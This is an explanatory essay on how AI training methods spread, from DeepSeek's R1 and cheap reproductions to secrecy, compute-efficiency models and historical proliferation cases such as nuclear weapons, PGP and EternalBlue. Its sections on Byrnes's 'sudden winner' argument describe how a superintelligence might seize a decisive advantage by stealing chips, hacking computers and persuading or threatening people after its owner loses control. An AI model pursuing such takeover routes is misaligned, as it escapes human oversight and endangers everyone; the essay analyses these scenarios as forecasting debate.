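### From o1 to R1 to a copy for $50

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results, but gave few details and hid the full reasoning from users so that nobody could copy it. Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ, 11 weeks after the o1 preview. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version of o1.

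DeepSeek explained its method in a paper:

1. It started with V3, a general language model that it had finished the month before.
2. It gave V3 mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check.
3. It rewarded the model for right answers, and over many rounds the model learned to reason at greater length and to correct its own mistakes.
4. It added curated examples so that the reasoning would be easier to read, and repeated the training.

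DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000. Training the base model, V3, would have cost about $5.6 million if DeepSeek had rented its 2,048 chips at $2 per chip per hour, excluding research and failed runs. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-3. So R1 depended on a large cluster, a good base model, years of published research on reinforcement learning, and the knowledge that OpenAI had already made the approach work.

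Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and a few colleagues reproduced its reinforcement learning method for under $30, though only on one simple game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They started with small open-weight models from Alibaba. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, only guessed, while those with 1.5 billion or more learned to try out solutions and check them.

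On 31 January a Stanford-led group released s1. They picked 1,000 questions, collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers, and trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters to imitate that reasoning and those answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about seven chip-hours, and press reports put the cost below $50. In Epoch AI's data, s1 scores 59.6% on a set of very hard science questions, compared with 60% for OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, and 75% for o1.

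The Alibaba model scored 47% before any reasoning training, so s1's training added about 13 points. A smaller model in the same Alibaba series took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is at least 60,000 times what an H100 can do in seven hours. The $50 covered only the last step, and Alibaba and Google had paid for the rest. Headlines about someone copying a leading model for tens of dollars usually describe a last step like this one.

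The history is still some evidence of how fast methods spread. Once OpenAI had shown that the idea worked, two other companies found a working method within four months, and no one has shown that they had a paper or a leak to work from. Once one of them published a method, students could reproduce its main effect in a week. Explaining a method that costs little to run seems to take very little time, but everything it ran on took longer to develop.

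### Downloading a model and training one

Finished models spread much faster than the ability to train them. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months applies to people who download a model and run it on a good gaming card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B fits on such a card, but training it took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 would need more than 200 years to perform.

The best open-weight models also come from large developers. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At the rental prices used earlier for gaming cards, and at a third of peak speed, training V4-Pro would have cost around $50 million. According to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, China supports Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the developer of GLM) with measures that include an $8 billion state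 fund. Developers also decide whether and when to release their weights. RedMonk found that companies now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and Meta has stopped releasing the weights of its best models.

A better measure of the ability to train is how the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level changes over time. Epoch AI's data allow a rough version of this comparison. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8 on the Capabilities Index. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released 15 months after GPT-4, scores 119.5, a difference within the margin of error. Training it took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of GPT-4's total, or roughly $2 million instead of $100 million at the same rental prices.

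The comparison makes Gemma look better than it should, because Google trained it partly by having it imitate a larger model, and the total leaves out that model's cost. Small models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. Even so, training a model of a given ability seems to become much cheaper within a year or two, though by then the leading developers have more capable models. A well-funded start-up can afford $2 million, but a hobbyist can't.

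These figures are only an indirect guide to how fast a cheap algorithm would spread. The lag between open and closed models overstates the delay because it includes the time a company needs to buy chips, gather data and finish a training run that lasts months, and a cheap algorithm would cut out most of that. But the companies doing the copying also employ some of the best engineers in the world, so the lag understates how long a small actor without them would need.

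### How long could a short algorithm stay secret?

Cryptography offers a few precedents, because its best ideas are short, valuable and easy to use once explained. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to send coded messages without sharing a secret key first. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, but three academics at MIT published the same method in 1977. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency. Two Israeli academics published it around 1990. RC4, a cipher that takes only a few lines of code, was a trade secret of the company RSA from 1987 until someone posted it anonymously to a mailing list in 1994.

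These secrets lasted 4, 16 and 7 years. Outsiders independently discovered two of them, and the other leaked. Three cases are weak evidence, especially since all three later became famous. AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in the 1970s, and far more money is at stake, so a similar secret would probably not last as long now.

A short algorithm is harder to guard than a trained model. The parameters of a large model fill a terabyte or more, and a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers, so copying them takes a long time and somebody may notice. An algorithm might fit on a few pages, and an employee could memorize the main idea without having to steal anything.

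If training is cheap, a very small team could do all the work, so fewer people would know a secret method. Suppose each person who knows it has a 2% chance per year of passing it on, whether by changing jobs, talking too much or selling it. A secret known to 20 people then has about a 67% chance of lasting a year, while one known to 200 has less than a 2% chance. The 2% is invented, but the difference between a small team and a large company would be big at any plausible rate.

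Outsiders would also be searching for the algorithm, and cheap experiments would let more of them try. If ten teams each had a 10% chance per year of finding it, at least one would succeed within a year about 65% of the time. Combined with the risk from 20 insiders, this leaves roughly a 23% chance that the secret survives the year. The teams' chances would depend on whether they knew there was something to find. A company would reveal that by using its general AI to earn money or win prizes, as OpenAI did with o1. It could keep the secret longer by hiding the AI completely, but it would have to give up most of the income.

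A rediscovery by one other company doesn't by itself give small actors the method, since that company may also keep it secret. They get it only if somebody publishes it, leaks it or finds it without a large organization. Whether the first few discoverers want to publish is therefore very important.

### Who is looking for a new method

Several well-funded companies are looking for alternatives to today's language models. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. Each company reportedly raised about a billion dollars in 2026. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI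 co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up in 2024, has raised more than that and publishes almost nothing about its methods. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he had ideas about why people learn from so few examples, but that researchers no longer discussed such ideas freely.

Other groups work in the open. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, builds learning systems modeled on columns of cells in the cortex and publishes its code as it goes. Samsung and Sapient Intelligence published the code for the tiny puzzle-solving models described earlier. Many academics who study learning in the brain also publish openly, as Byrnes pointed out. Ndea, a lab Chollet started in 2025, looks for short programs that explain a set of examples, but it isn't especially open about its work.

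If a billion-dollar start-up develops the cheap algorithm, its investors will want to keep it private, at least at first. If an academic or a non-profit develops it, they might publish it before anyone realizes how important it is. The time other developers need to catch up would then depend only on how hard the method is to use.

The large AI companies also have a good chance of finding a cheap training method. They employ thousands of researchers, can test a new idea at many model sizes within days, and increasingly use their own language models to help with the work. Small actors can use language models too, but mostly open ones that are several months behind.

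### What a copier would still lack

Ryan, a critic of Byrnes, imagined a 30-page guide to language models. Such a guide would leave out a lot of know-how, much of it about training at large scale. Engineers had to learn how to keep thousands of chips busy, what to do when one fails, and how to predict from a small test whether a large run will work. Anyone training on ten gaming graphics cards can ignore most of this.

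Training a system that learns the way a brain does might also take know-how that papers often leave out, sometimes on purpose, such as a particular order of lessons, a well-chosen set of rewards, and settings that only work within a narrow range. A lack of hands-on skill has slowed weapons programs that had the written instructions. But software developers can share their exact code and settings, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 even listed approaches that had failed.

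A developer copying a method without its exact settings has to find them by trial and error, and each failed run costs as much as a successful one unless the fault shows up early. At $5,000 a run, 20 failures cost $100,000, and a developer with only ten cards would need more than two years to run them. At $500,000 a run, they cost $10 million, more than most small actors have. Missing know-how is therefore a bigger obstacle when the algorithm is more expensive. Thousands of groups might be able to afford one run of a method that needs about 10^23 FLOP, but only a few hundred might get it to work.

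If someone published working code for a method that runs on ten gaming cards, skilled amateurs would probably have it running within weeks, as Pan's group did with reinforcement learning. With a paper but no code, it might take them several months to a couple of years. If they knew only that some company had done it, they would have to wait for a leak or for someone else to discover the method, which could take years, judging by the cryptography cases.

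## Would the first developer stay ahead or stop the others?

The first developer to get a cheap algorithm working would have a head start of weeks if it published its code, or perhaps years if it kept the method secret. It could use that time to build an AI far stronger than anyone else's, and perhaps to stop others from building one. Fewer people might therefore end up with their own general AI than could afford to train one.

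### Why a better algorithm also helps the giants

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled what happens as training gets cheaper. They separate a model's performance, which developers can measure directly (how well it predicts the next word, for instance), from its capabilities, meaning what it can do in the world. Performance depends on spending as follows:

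performance = f_a(f_h(dollars spent))

Here f_h converts dollars into arithmetic and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts arithmetic into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Each year, these improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raise the performance that a fixed budget can buy (the performance effect).

Suppose a small lab can spend $500,000 on a training run and a giant company $500 million. At the rental prices used earlier, those budgets buy about 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Someone then publishes an algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the arithmetic, and both developers adopt it. Suppose also that a dangerous capability X required 10^24 FLOP with the old algorithm, and a more dangerous capability Y required 10^27.

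| Developer | Compute it can buy | What that is worth in old-algorithm FLOP | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 | It can now train a model with X |
| Giant company | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 | It already had X and can now train a model with Y |

The price of X has fallen from $5 million to $500,000. By the rough counts given earlier, that raises the number of organizations able to train it from perhaps a few thousand to as many as a few tens of thousands.

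The giant still has a thousand times as much compute as the small lab. Ryan estimates that for language models a tenfold increase in effective compute raises performance by about one standard deviation of human ability, roughly the distance between an average person and someone who outperforms 84% of people. On that estimate, if both developers become ten times as efficient, each gains one standard deviation and the giant stays three ahead. If performance grows with the logarithm of efficiency times compute, any shared efficiency improvement adds the same amount to both developers' performance, so it can't close the gap.

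As training has become more efficient, the leaders have pulled further ahead because they have also spent more. A few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI noted that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been falling about threefold a year, yet spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era. Better algorithms made large training runs more worthwhile. The growth in spending could reverse if AI ran out of new uses, as happened with ordinary computers, where spending rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell.

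### Where the model could fail

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They later relax these assumptions.

Equal access to the improvement is doubtful if it is a single valuable secret. A large company that found the cheap algorithm and kept it private would widen its lead. A small team that found it first would briefly have a capability that no large company had, until the large companies learned the method and ran it with a thousand times the compute.

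The algorithm might also work better at one scale than another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if a new technique helps both sides equally, but that some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would help larger or smaller runs more. Byrnes thinks the curves that relate compute to performance in language models will be irrelevant to it.

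Followers can also train on a leader's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The gains are smaller for smaller models. When developers trained Alibaba models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 73% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against R1's 80%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 29%. A small developer who tried to copy a leading model's general ability into one that fits on a gaming card would probably lose much of it.

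Small developers would gain more from flattening returns to compute than from any of this. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so having a thousand times more compute adds almost nothing. If general ability had a similar ceiling, the access effect would continue after the performance effect had run out, and small developers would gradually catch up. A large developer could still run many more copies of its AI.

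The model is least reassuring where the danger depends on an absolute level of capability. Once a small lab can train a model with a dangerous capability, a large developer's more advanced capabilities help only if they can be used to defend against it. Loss of control is an even harder problem. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers might correctly judge a model to be uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, but that rising efficiency would keep increasing the number of people who could build one. A leader that slowed down to work on safety would also lose some of its lead.

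### Byrnes's case for a sudden winner

Pilz and colleagues assume that large companies and small labs improve steadily along the same path from different starting points. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research (30 would be fifteen researchers working for two years). He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which language models cross the same gap after millions of person-years of work, most of it done by AIs.

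His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People will ignore a new kind of AI until it does something that language models can't, and language models can already do a great deal.
2. A brain-like AI can't get a quick start by imitating human text. It has to work out language, reasoning and everything else for itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go from scratch.
3. Any flaw that would keep it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from getting this far. By the time it impresses anyone, its designers have therefore solved nearly every problem.
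4. They can then improve on the brain in fairly obvious ways, by adding neurons, running the system faster, making copies, and merging what the copies learn.

Byrnes thinks a training run would take a couple of weeks, so he puts the calendar time at two years at most. He wouldn't rule out a single run that passes both thresholds in the same week. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't require the AI to improve its own code, though he thinks it could.

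He also doubts that anyone would sell the early versions. Training would be so cheap that developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for the next run, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than preparing a product. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that had never used brain-like AI and had no defenses against it.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the hardest to check. AlphaZero learned games with fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, and running a company offers none of these. Ryan points out that even in chess and Go, computers took many years to go from the level of a decent human player to surpassing the best.

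### Free energy

Byrnes uses the idea of "free energy", which he credits to Yudkowsky by way of Christiano, to explain why he thinks the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage. Free energy means unexploited opportunities to gain power or influence. His examples are profitable deals nobody has made, computer chips nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price, and people nobody has yet manipulated or taught to resist manipulation.

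More capable agents find more free energy, meaning opportunities that others haven't exploited. An average trader may find no easy profits in a market where a much better one finds plenty, and an ordinary hacker can't get into a system that a superintelligence could enter at once. Christiano hoped that well-behaved AIs would gradually use up these opportunities, so that a dangerous AI arriving later would find few left to exploit. Byrnes thinks there would be no time for this if AI went from useless to superintelligent within two years.

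He also considers a slower scenario in which AIs of middling ability spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrives. He says they would take the opportunities they could see, but the superintelligence would still find an enormous number that they couldn't. He thinks adding a stage of genius-level AI in between wouldn't change this, because at least one of the steps would still be big enough for the newer AI to overpower everything before it.

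Whether that is right depends on the number of steps. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is a thousand times as powerful as today's best systems. If it takes three equal steps to get there, each new system is ten times as powerful as the last. With ten steps, each is about twice as powerful, and with thirty, each is about 26% more powerful, which doesn't seem like enough to overpower everyone else. Byrnes grants that sufficiently gradual progress would change the outcome, but he doesn't find progress that gradual plausible.

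He also doesn't think banning secret development would help, because publishing everything would make progress even faster and a small group with a few chips could ignore the ban. He expects early gains to compound, since the first AI to steal some chips could use them to steal more.

### The gradualist reply

Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so the change would be obvious. He reasons that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the full version, so if many people want it, somebody will build and sell the worse version first. Weaker AIs would then have changed the world before superintelligence arrived, and rivals would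 have strong systems of their own. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Byrnes answers that useful inventions sometimes arrive late and all at once. His examples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, which people could have made years earlier. He also questions what would slow progress on a brain-like AI. Gradualists can say of any one ingredient, such as speed or copying, that developers will already have used it to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. But some weakness must still let the AI be impressive while keeping it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes can't think of one that would. He adds that if developers did get stuck, they would have about 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult.

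Ryan expects the first versions to be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he thinks closing that gap would take a good while. In the meantime, progress could depend on how quickly people built bigger clusters. The commenter who thinks evolution found the brain's algorithm in useful steps suggests there may be about 20 steps, each hard to discover. Another replies that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines.

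Ryan gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. This scenario is stricter than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. Ryan gives a 10% chance that, before AIs can fully automate AI research, there is any sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He counts the recent surge of investment in AI as about two-to-one evidence for gradualism, because gradualists predicted it. That investment is weaker evidence about a kind of AI that hardly anyone has invested in yet.

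A gradual takeoff could still produce one winner. Kokotajlo (2019) disputes the usual objection that no project could out-invent the rest of the world and that coalitions would form against a frontrunner. He takes a gradual or "soft" takeoff to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace a one-year lead would equal 10 to 100 years of industrial progress, and some countries with leads that large conquered others. But the comparison works only if the follower stays a full year behind, and followers would be speeding up too. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw.

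### What it would take to stop everyone else

A superintelligence would still need electricity, chips and people to maintain them. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that this would slow a takeover considerably. He thinks an AI would need at least a year of real-world experiments before it could replace the world's supply chains, and that it would lose its own power supply if it disrupted them too early. Byrnes replies that the AI could earn or steal money, break into computers, and hire, persuade or threaten people to do what it wanted. He notes that Stalin took control of a country with ordinary human intelligence. The commenter answers that Stalin needed years and inherited a party and a state.

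An AI could stop its rivals from training without running the world. If training general AI took giant data centers, the leading AI might only have to disable a few hundred buildings. If ten gaming cards were enough, it would have to find or control millions of privately owned computers, or watch the people who use them. Cheap training therefore makes stopping everyone else harder, even if it makes getting ahead easier. A company's AI could be strong enough to beat any rival company and still fail to detect a group working in a garage.

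### How the lead and the speed of gain decide the outcome

The gap between the first developer and the next depends on how long the lead is and how fast the AI improves during it. The table compares the lead with the time an AI needs to go from roughly human ability to being able to overpower everyone else, assuming it improves at a steady pace.

| Lead over the next developer | If the climb takes two weeks | If it takes two years | If it takes ten years |
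|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | The leader has finished when the next developer starts | 2% finished | Less than 1% finished |
| Six months | Finished | 25% finished | 5% finished |
| Two years | Finished | Finished | 20% finished |

Once the leader has built a general AI, that system could become dominant. Its owner, or the AI itself if the owner has lost control, would then decide whether anyone else could train one. Byrnes mentions that such a system could secure the world's data centers against other AIs and then delete itself, or hand its power to some institution. If it did nothing to stop small developers, they would train their own. If the algorithm became public before anyone had built a general AI, any of thousands of groups could finish first, quite possibly one that had skipped its safety work.

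The most likely result is a few leaders with many followers, if the first developer's lead lasts for only part of the climb in capability and extra compute keeps improving results. The largest companies would stay close to each other because they have similar budgets and copy each other's methods, while small actors would remain far behind, as in the example of the lab and the giant. The small actors would still reach dangerous capabilities eventually. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before then the critical period, when only the leaders have a capability and governments can still prepare. How much harm followed would depend largely on whether the leaders could protect everyone else.

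Many developers would stay nearly equal only if the first one's lead was short, capabilities improved slowly and extra compute helped little. Proliferation to small actors matters most in this case, because no developer could restrain the others and each new one could do serious damage. This case also looks the least likely to last. Byrnes and Ryan disagree about almost everything else here, but both think AI could go far beyond human ability, which would leave a lot of room for the largest developers to improve their AI with extra compute.

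However, small actors could match the largest developers in one dangerous skill while trailing them in general ability. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which a single gaming card at full speed could perform in two weeks. They warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that even a much better AI would not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

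## What happened when earlier dangerous technologies reached small groups?

Governments have tried for decades to keep dangerous technologies away from small groups, with mixed results. No small group has built a nuclear weapon in the 80 years since the first one, but criminals were using a secret US government hacking tool within weeks of its leak. Much of the difference is due to what a group needed besides information.

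### Nuclear weapons

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a classified project to test how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to get the bomb.

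The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that no one's facial expressions would give anything away. They finished after about three person-years of work. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, reports that the physicists learned only after their final briefing that the bomb would probably have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

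The government's report drew a lot of attention when it became public in 2003. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, summarizes it as saying that essentially no secrets were left in designing nuclear weapons. But the experiment was an easier test than that suggests. James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Livermore experts checked the design with better software and disagreed with some of the results, though censors have removed most of their critique.

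Above all, the physicists never had to build anything. According to an appendix to the report, the plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, and running them would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are fissile materials, meaning they can sustain a nuclear explosion, and every country that has them guards them. International inspectors also check civilian reactors for missing material.

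The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. All of them are states, and no small group has harmed anyone with a nuclear explosion.

### Skills that nobody can write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi think fissile material is only part of the explanation. They emphasize tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. For an article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programs.

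Nuclear weapons programs were usually harder than their founders expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. American officials said China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, but Pakistan still took several years to master part of it. Iraq bought much of the specialized equipment it wanted in the 1980s but had not built a bomb by 1991, mostly because it lacked skilled people.

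Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds an American case. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this evidence has gaps. Almost every program also had to produce its own fissile material, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress hands-on experience, but those who favored a ban agreed that such experience mattered. A group that obtained fissile material might also be satisfied with a crude bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, argued in the 1970s that building one was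 feasible, but others in the field disagreed.

Machines can also replace tacit skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that every biology laboratory now uses. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later built machines to do this work, and laboratories now only have to train people to use them.

### Strong encryption

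Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies had the best methods first. In 1977, academics published a method for sending secret messages to strangers, but ordinary people had no convenient way to use it until 1991, when Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Someone put it on the internet, and it was soon available abroad.

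American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a license. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book during the investigation, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version of the program back into a computer.

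Companies had to sell a weaker product abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a computer that tried a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^22 years. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with computers at his research institute. The government largely abandoned the controls in January 2000.

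US export controls on encryption did little to stop a determined group, which could download PGP, but they left millions of ordinary users abroad with weak protection. Web software kept the weak "export" settings for so long that researchers could still exploit them in 2015.

PGP was hard to use, which probably slowed its adoption more than the law did. In a 1999 study, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with it, and most failed. By 2016, WhatsApp was encrypting the messages of a billion people, who didn't need to know anything about encryption.

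Criminals use strong encryption to hide from the police and to lock victims' files for ransom. But it also protects banking, shopping and private conversation, and it helps defenders much more than attackers because scrambling a message takes little computing power and unscrambling it without the key is practically impossible. The police have found ways around it. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators read messages on EncroChat, a phone network popular with drug gangs, by hacking the phones themselves. The investigation led to more than 6,500 arrests.

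### The horsepox reconstruction

In November 2016, David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told a World Health Organization committee that his laboratory had reconstructed horsepox, a virus that is probably extinct in nature. A drug company had paid for the work, hoping to develop a vaccine.

Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, but it worried the committee because it is related to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the 20th century. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep samples. Governments had argued for decades about whether to destroy them. If a laboratory could reconstruct a related virus, destroying the samples would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

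*Science* reported the project in July 2017 and put its cost at about $100,000. The WHO committee wrote that the work had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time, and suggested that the authorities involved might not have understood its significance. Two journals turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after a committee there decided the benefits outweighed the risks.

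Critics such as Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought no single laboratory or journal should make such a decision. Evans said he might have increased the risk by showing what was possible, but that the risk had always been there. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on nuclear weapons gives the critics some support. They found that a successful program helps others even if it reveals no methods, because people try harder and persist longer when they know something is feasible.

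No small group is known to have followed Evans, and no known harm has resulted. The committee members who judged that the work took no exceptional skill were specialists, and they were assessing a laboratory that had studied this family of viruses for many years. An outsider with the same budget would probably find it far harder. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA also check orders against lists of dangerous organisms, though most countries don't legally require it. These checks restrict access somewhat, as guards do for plutonium, but synthetic DNA has many more suppliers and thousands of legitimate uses.

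### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a National Security Agency tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to get into computers over a network without anybody clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a free fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

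Criminals soon used it to make other people's computers mine cryptocurrency. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, a program called WannaCry began spreading between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Within hours a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in the program's code. WannaCry turned out to check this address before doing any damage, so registering it largely stopped the attack.

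NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, which lost about $300 million. A former White House adviser put the total damage at about $10 billion. Unlike WannaCry, it could also spread using stolen passwords, so it could move from one computer without Microsoft's fix to others that had it.

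The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. The leak made the tool available to anyone, but two states did most of the damage. Criminals, who mainly wanted money, had little reason to cause as much damage. Even WannaCry earned only about $140,000 in ransom.

The five years of secrecy and the four weeks to a global attack fit the pattern of earlier cryptography cases, in which a method stayed secret for years and then became available to anyone. Although the fix was free and had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, it spread far more slowly than the tool.

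### Armed drones

The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001, and for years only a few wealthy countries could do the same. Then electronics companies began selling cheap quadcopters with good cameras and automatic stabilization, and by late 2016 the Islamic State was attaching explosives to them. An American general later said that 70 drones had been in the air on one day of the battle for Mosul, nearly halting the Iraqi advance. Most of the group's drones could carry only a small charge, and its car bombs remained far deadlier. Captured paperwork shows that the group ran a purchasing system and used standard forms to record flights.

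In *Power to the People*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin gives earlier examples of dangerous technologies reaching individuals and small groups (reviewed by Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021, in *Roundtable XII-14*). In 2011 an American physics student planned to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled plane, but the police arrested him first. Students at the University of Virginia later printed a drone in about 30 hours for less than $2,500 and used an Android phone to navigate it.

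Drones have done the most damage when a state helped. In September 2019 an attack on two Saudi oil facilities briefly halved the country's production. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility, but the United States blamed Iran, and United Nations investigators later doubted that the Houthis had launched it. Hamas dropped explosives from small drones on Israeli border posts in October 2023 as part of a much larger assault.

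Manufacturers can make misuse harder. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, blocked its products from flying over parts of Iraq and Syria in 2017. Users can get around such blocks, which also don't affect people who build their own drones. Jamming and nets stop some attacks, but the defender often has to spend much more than the attacker.

### Why some technologies spread faster than others

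*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) sets out adoption capacity theory. Under this theory, anyone adopting a new way of fighting needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to reorganize itself around it.

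Horowitz expected older groups to be less flexible and so slower to take up suicide bombing, and his data seemed to support this. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, argue that the support disappears once they correct problems in his research design. They think groups turned to suicide bombing mainly because their enemies had much better technology. In a later exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international relations scholars, they also argued that a group's size is a better guide to its flexibility than its age. The Islamic State's use of drones fits both explanations, because the group was organized for rapid change and badly outgunned.

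Cronin is more interested in who controls an invention. In a closed period of innovation, governments and a scientific elite restrict access to new technology, as they did with nuclear weapons. In an open one, anybody can buy an invention, change it and find new uses. Her main example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented in the 1860s for mining and construction. Armies found it too unstable for artillery, but anarchists and other revolutionaries quickly used it in bombs. Despite Nobel's patents, competitors sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines relied on.

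The AK-47 rifle began as a closed technology, which the Soviet Union withheld even from its North Korean allies during the Korean War. After 1956 it supplied the rifle to friendly governments, several of which made their own. Cronin notes that rebels won about 35% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She considers the rifle one of several causes, which seems right, since the European empires also ended in that period.

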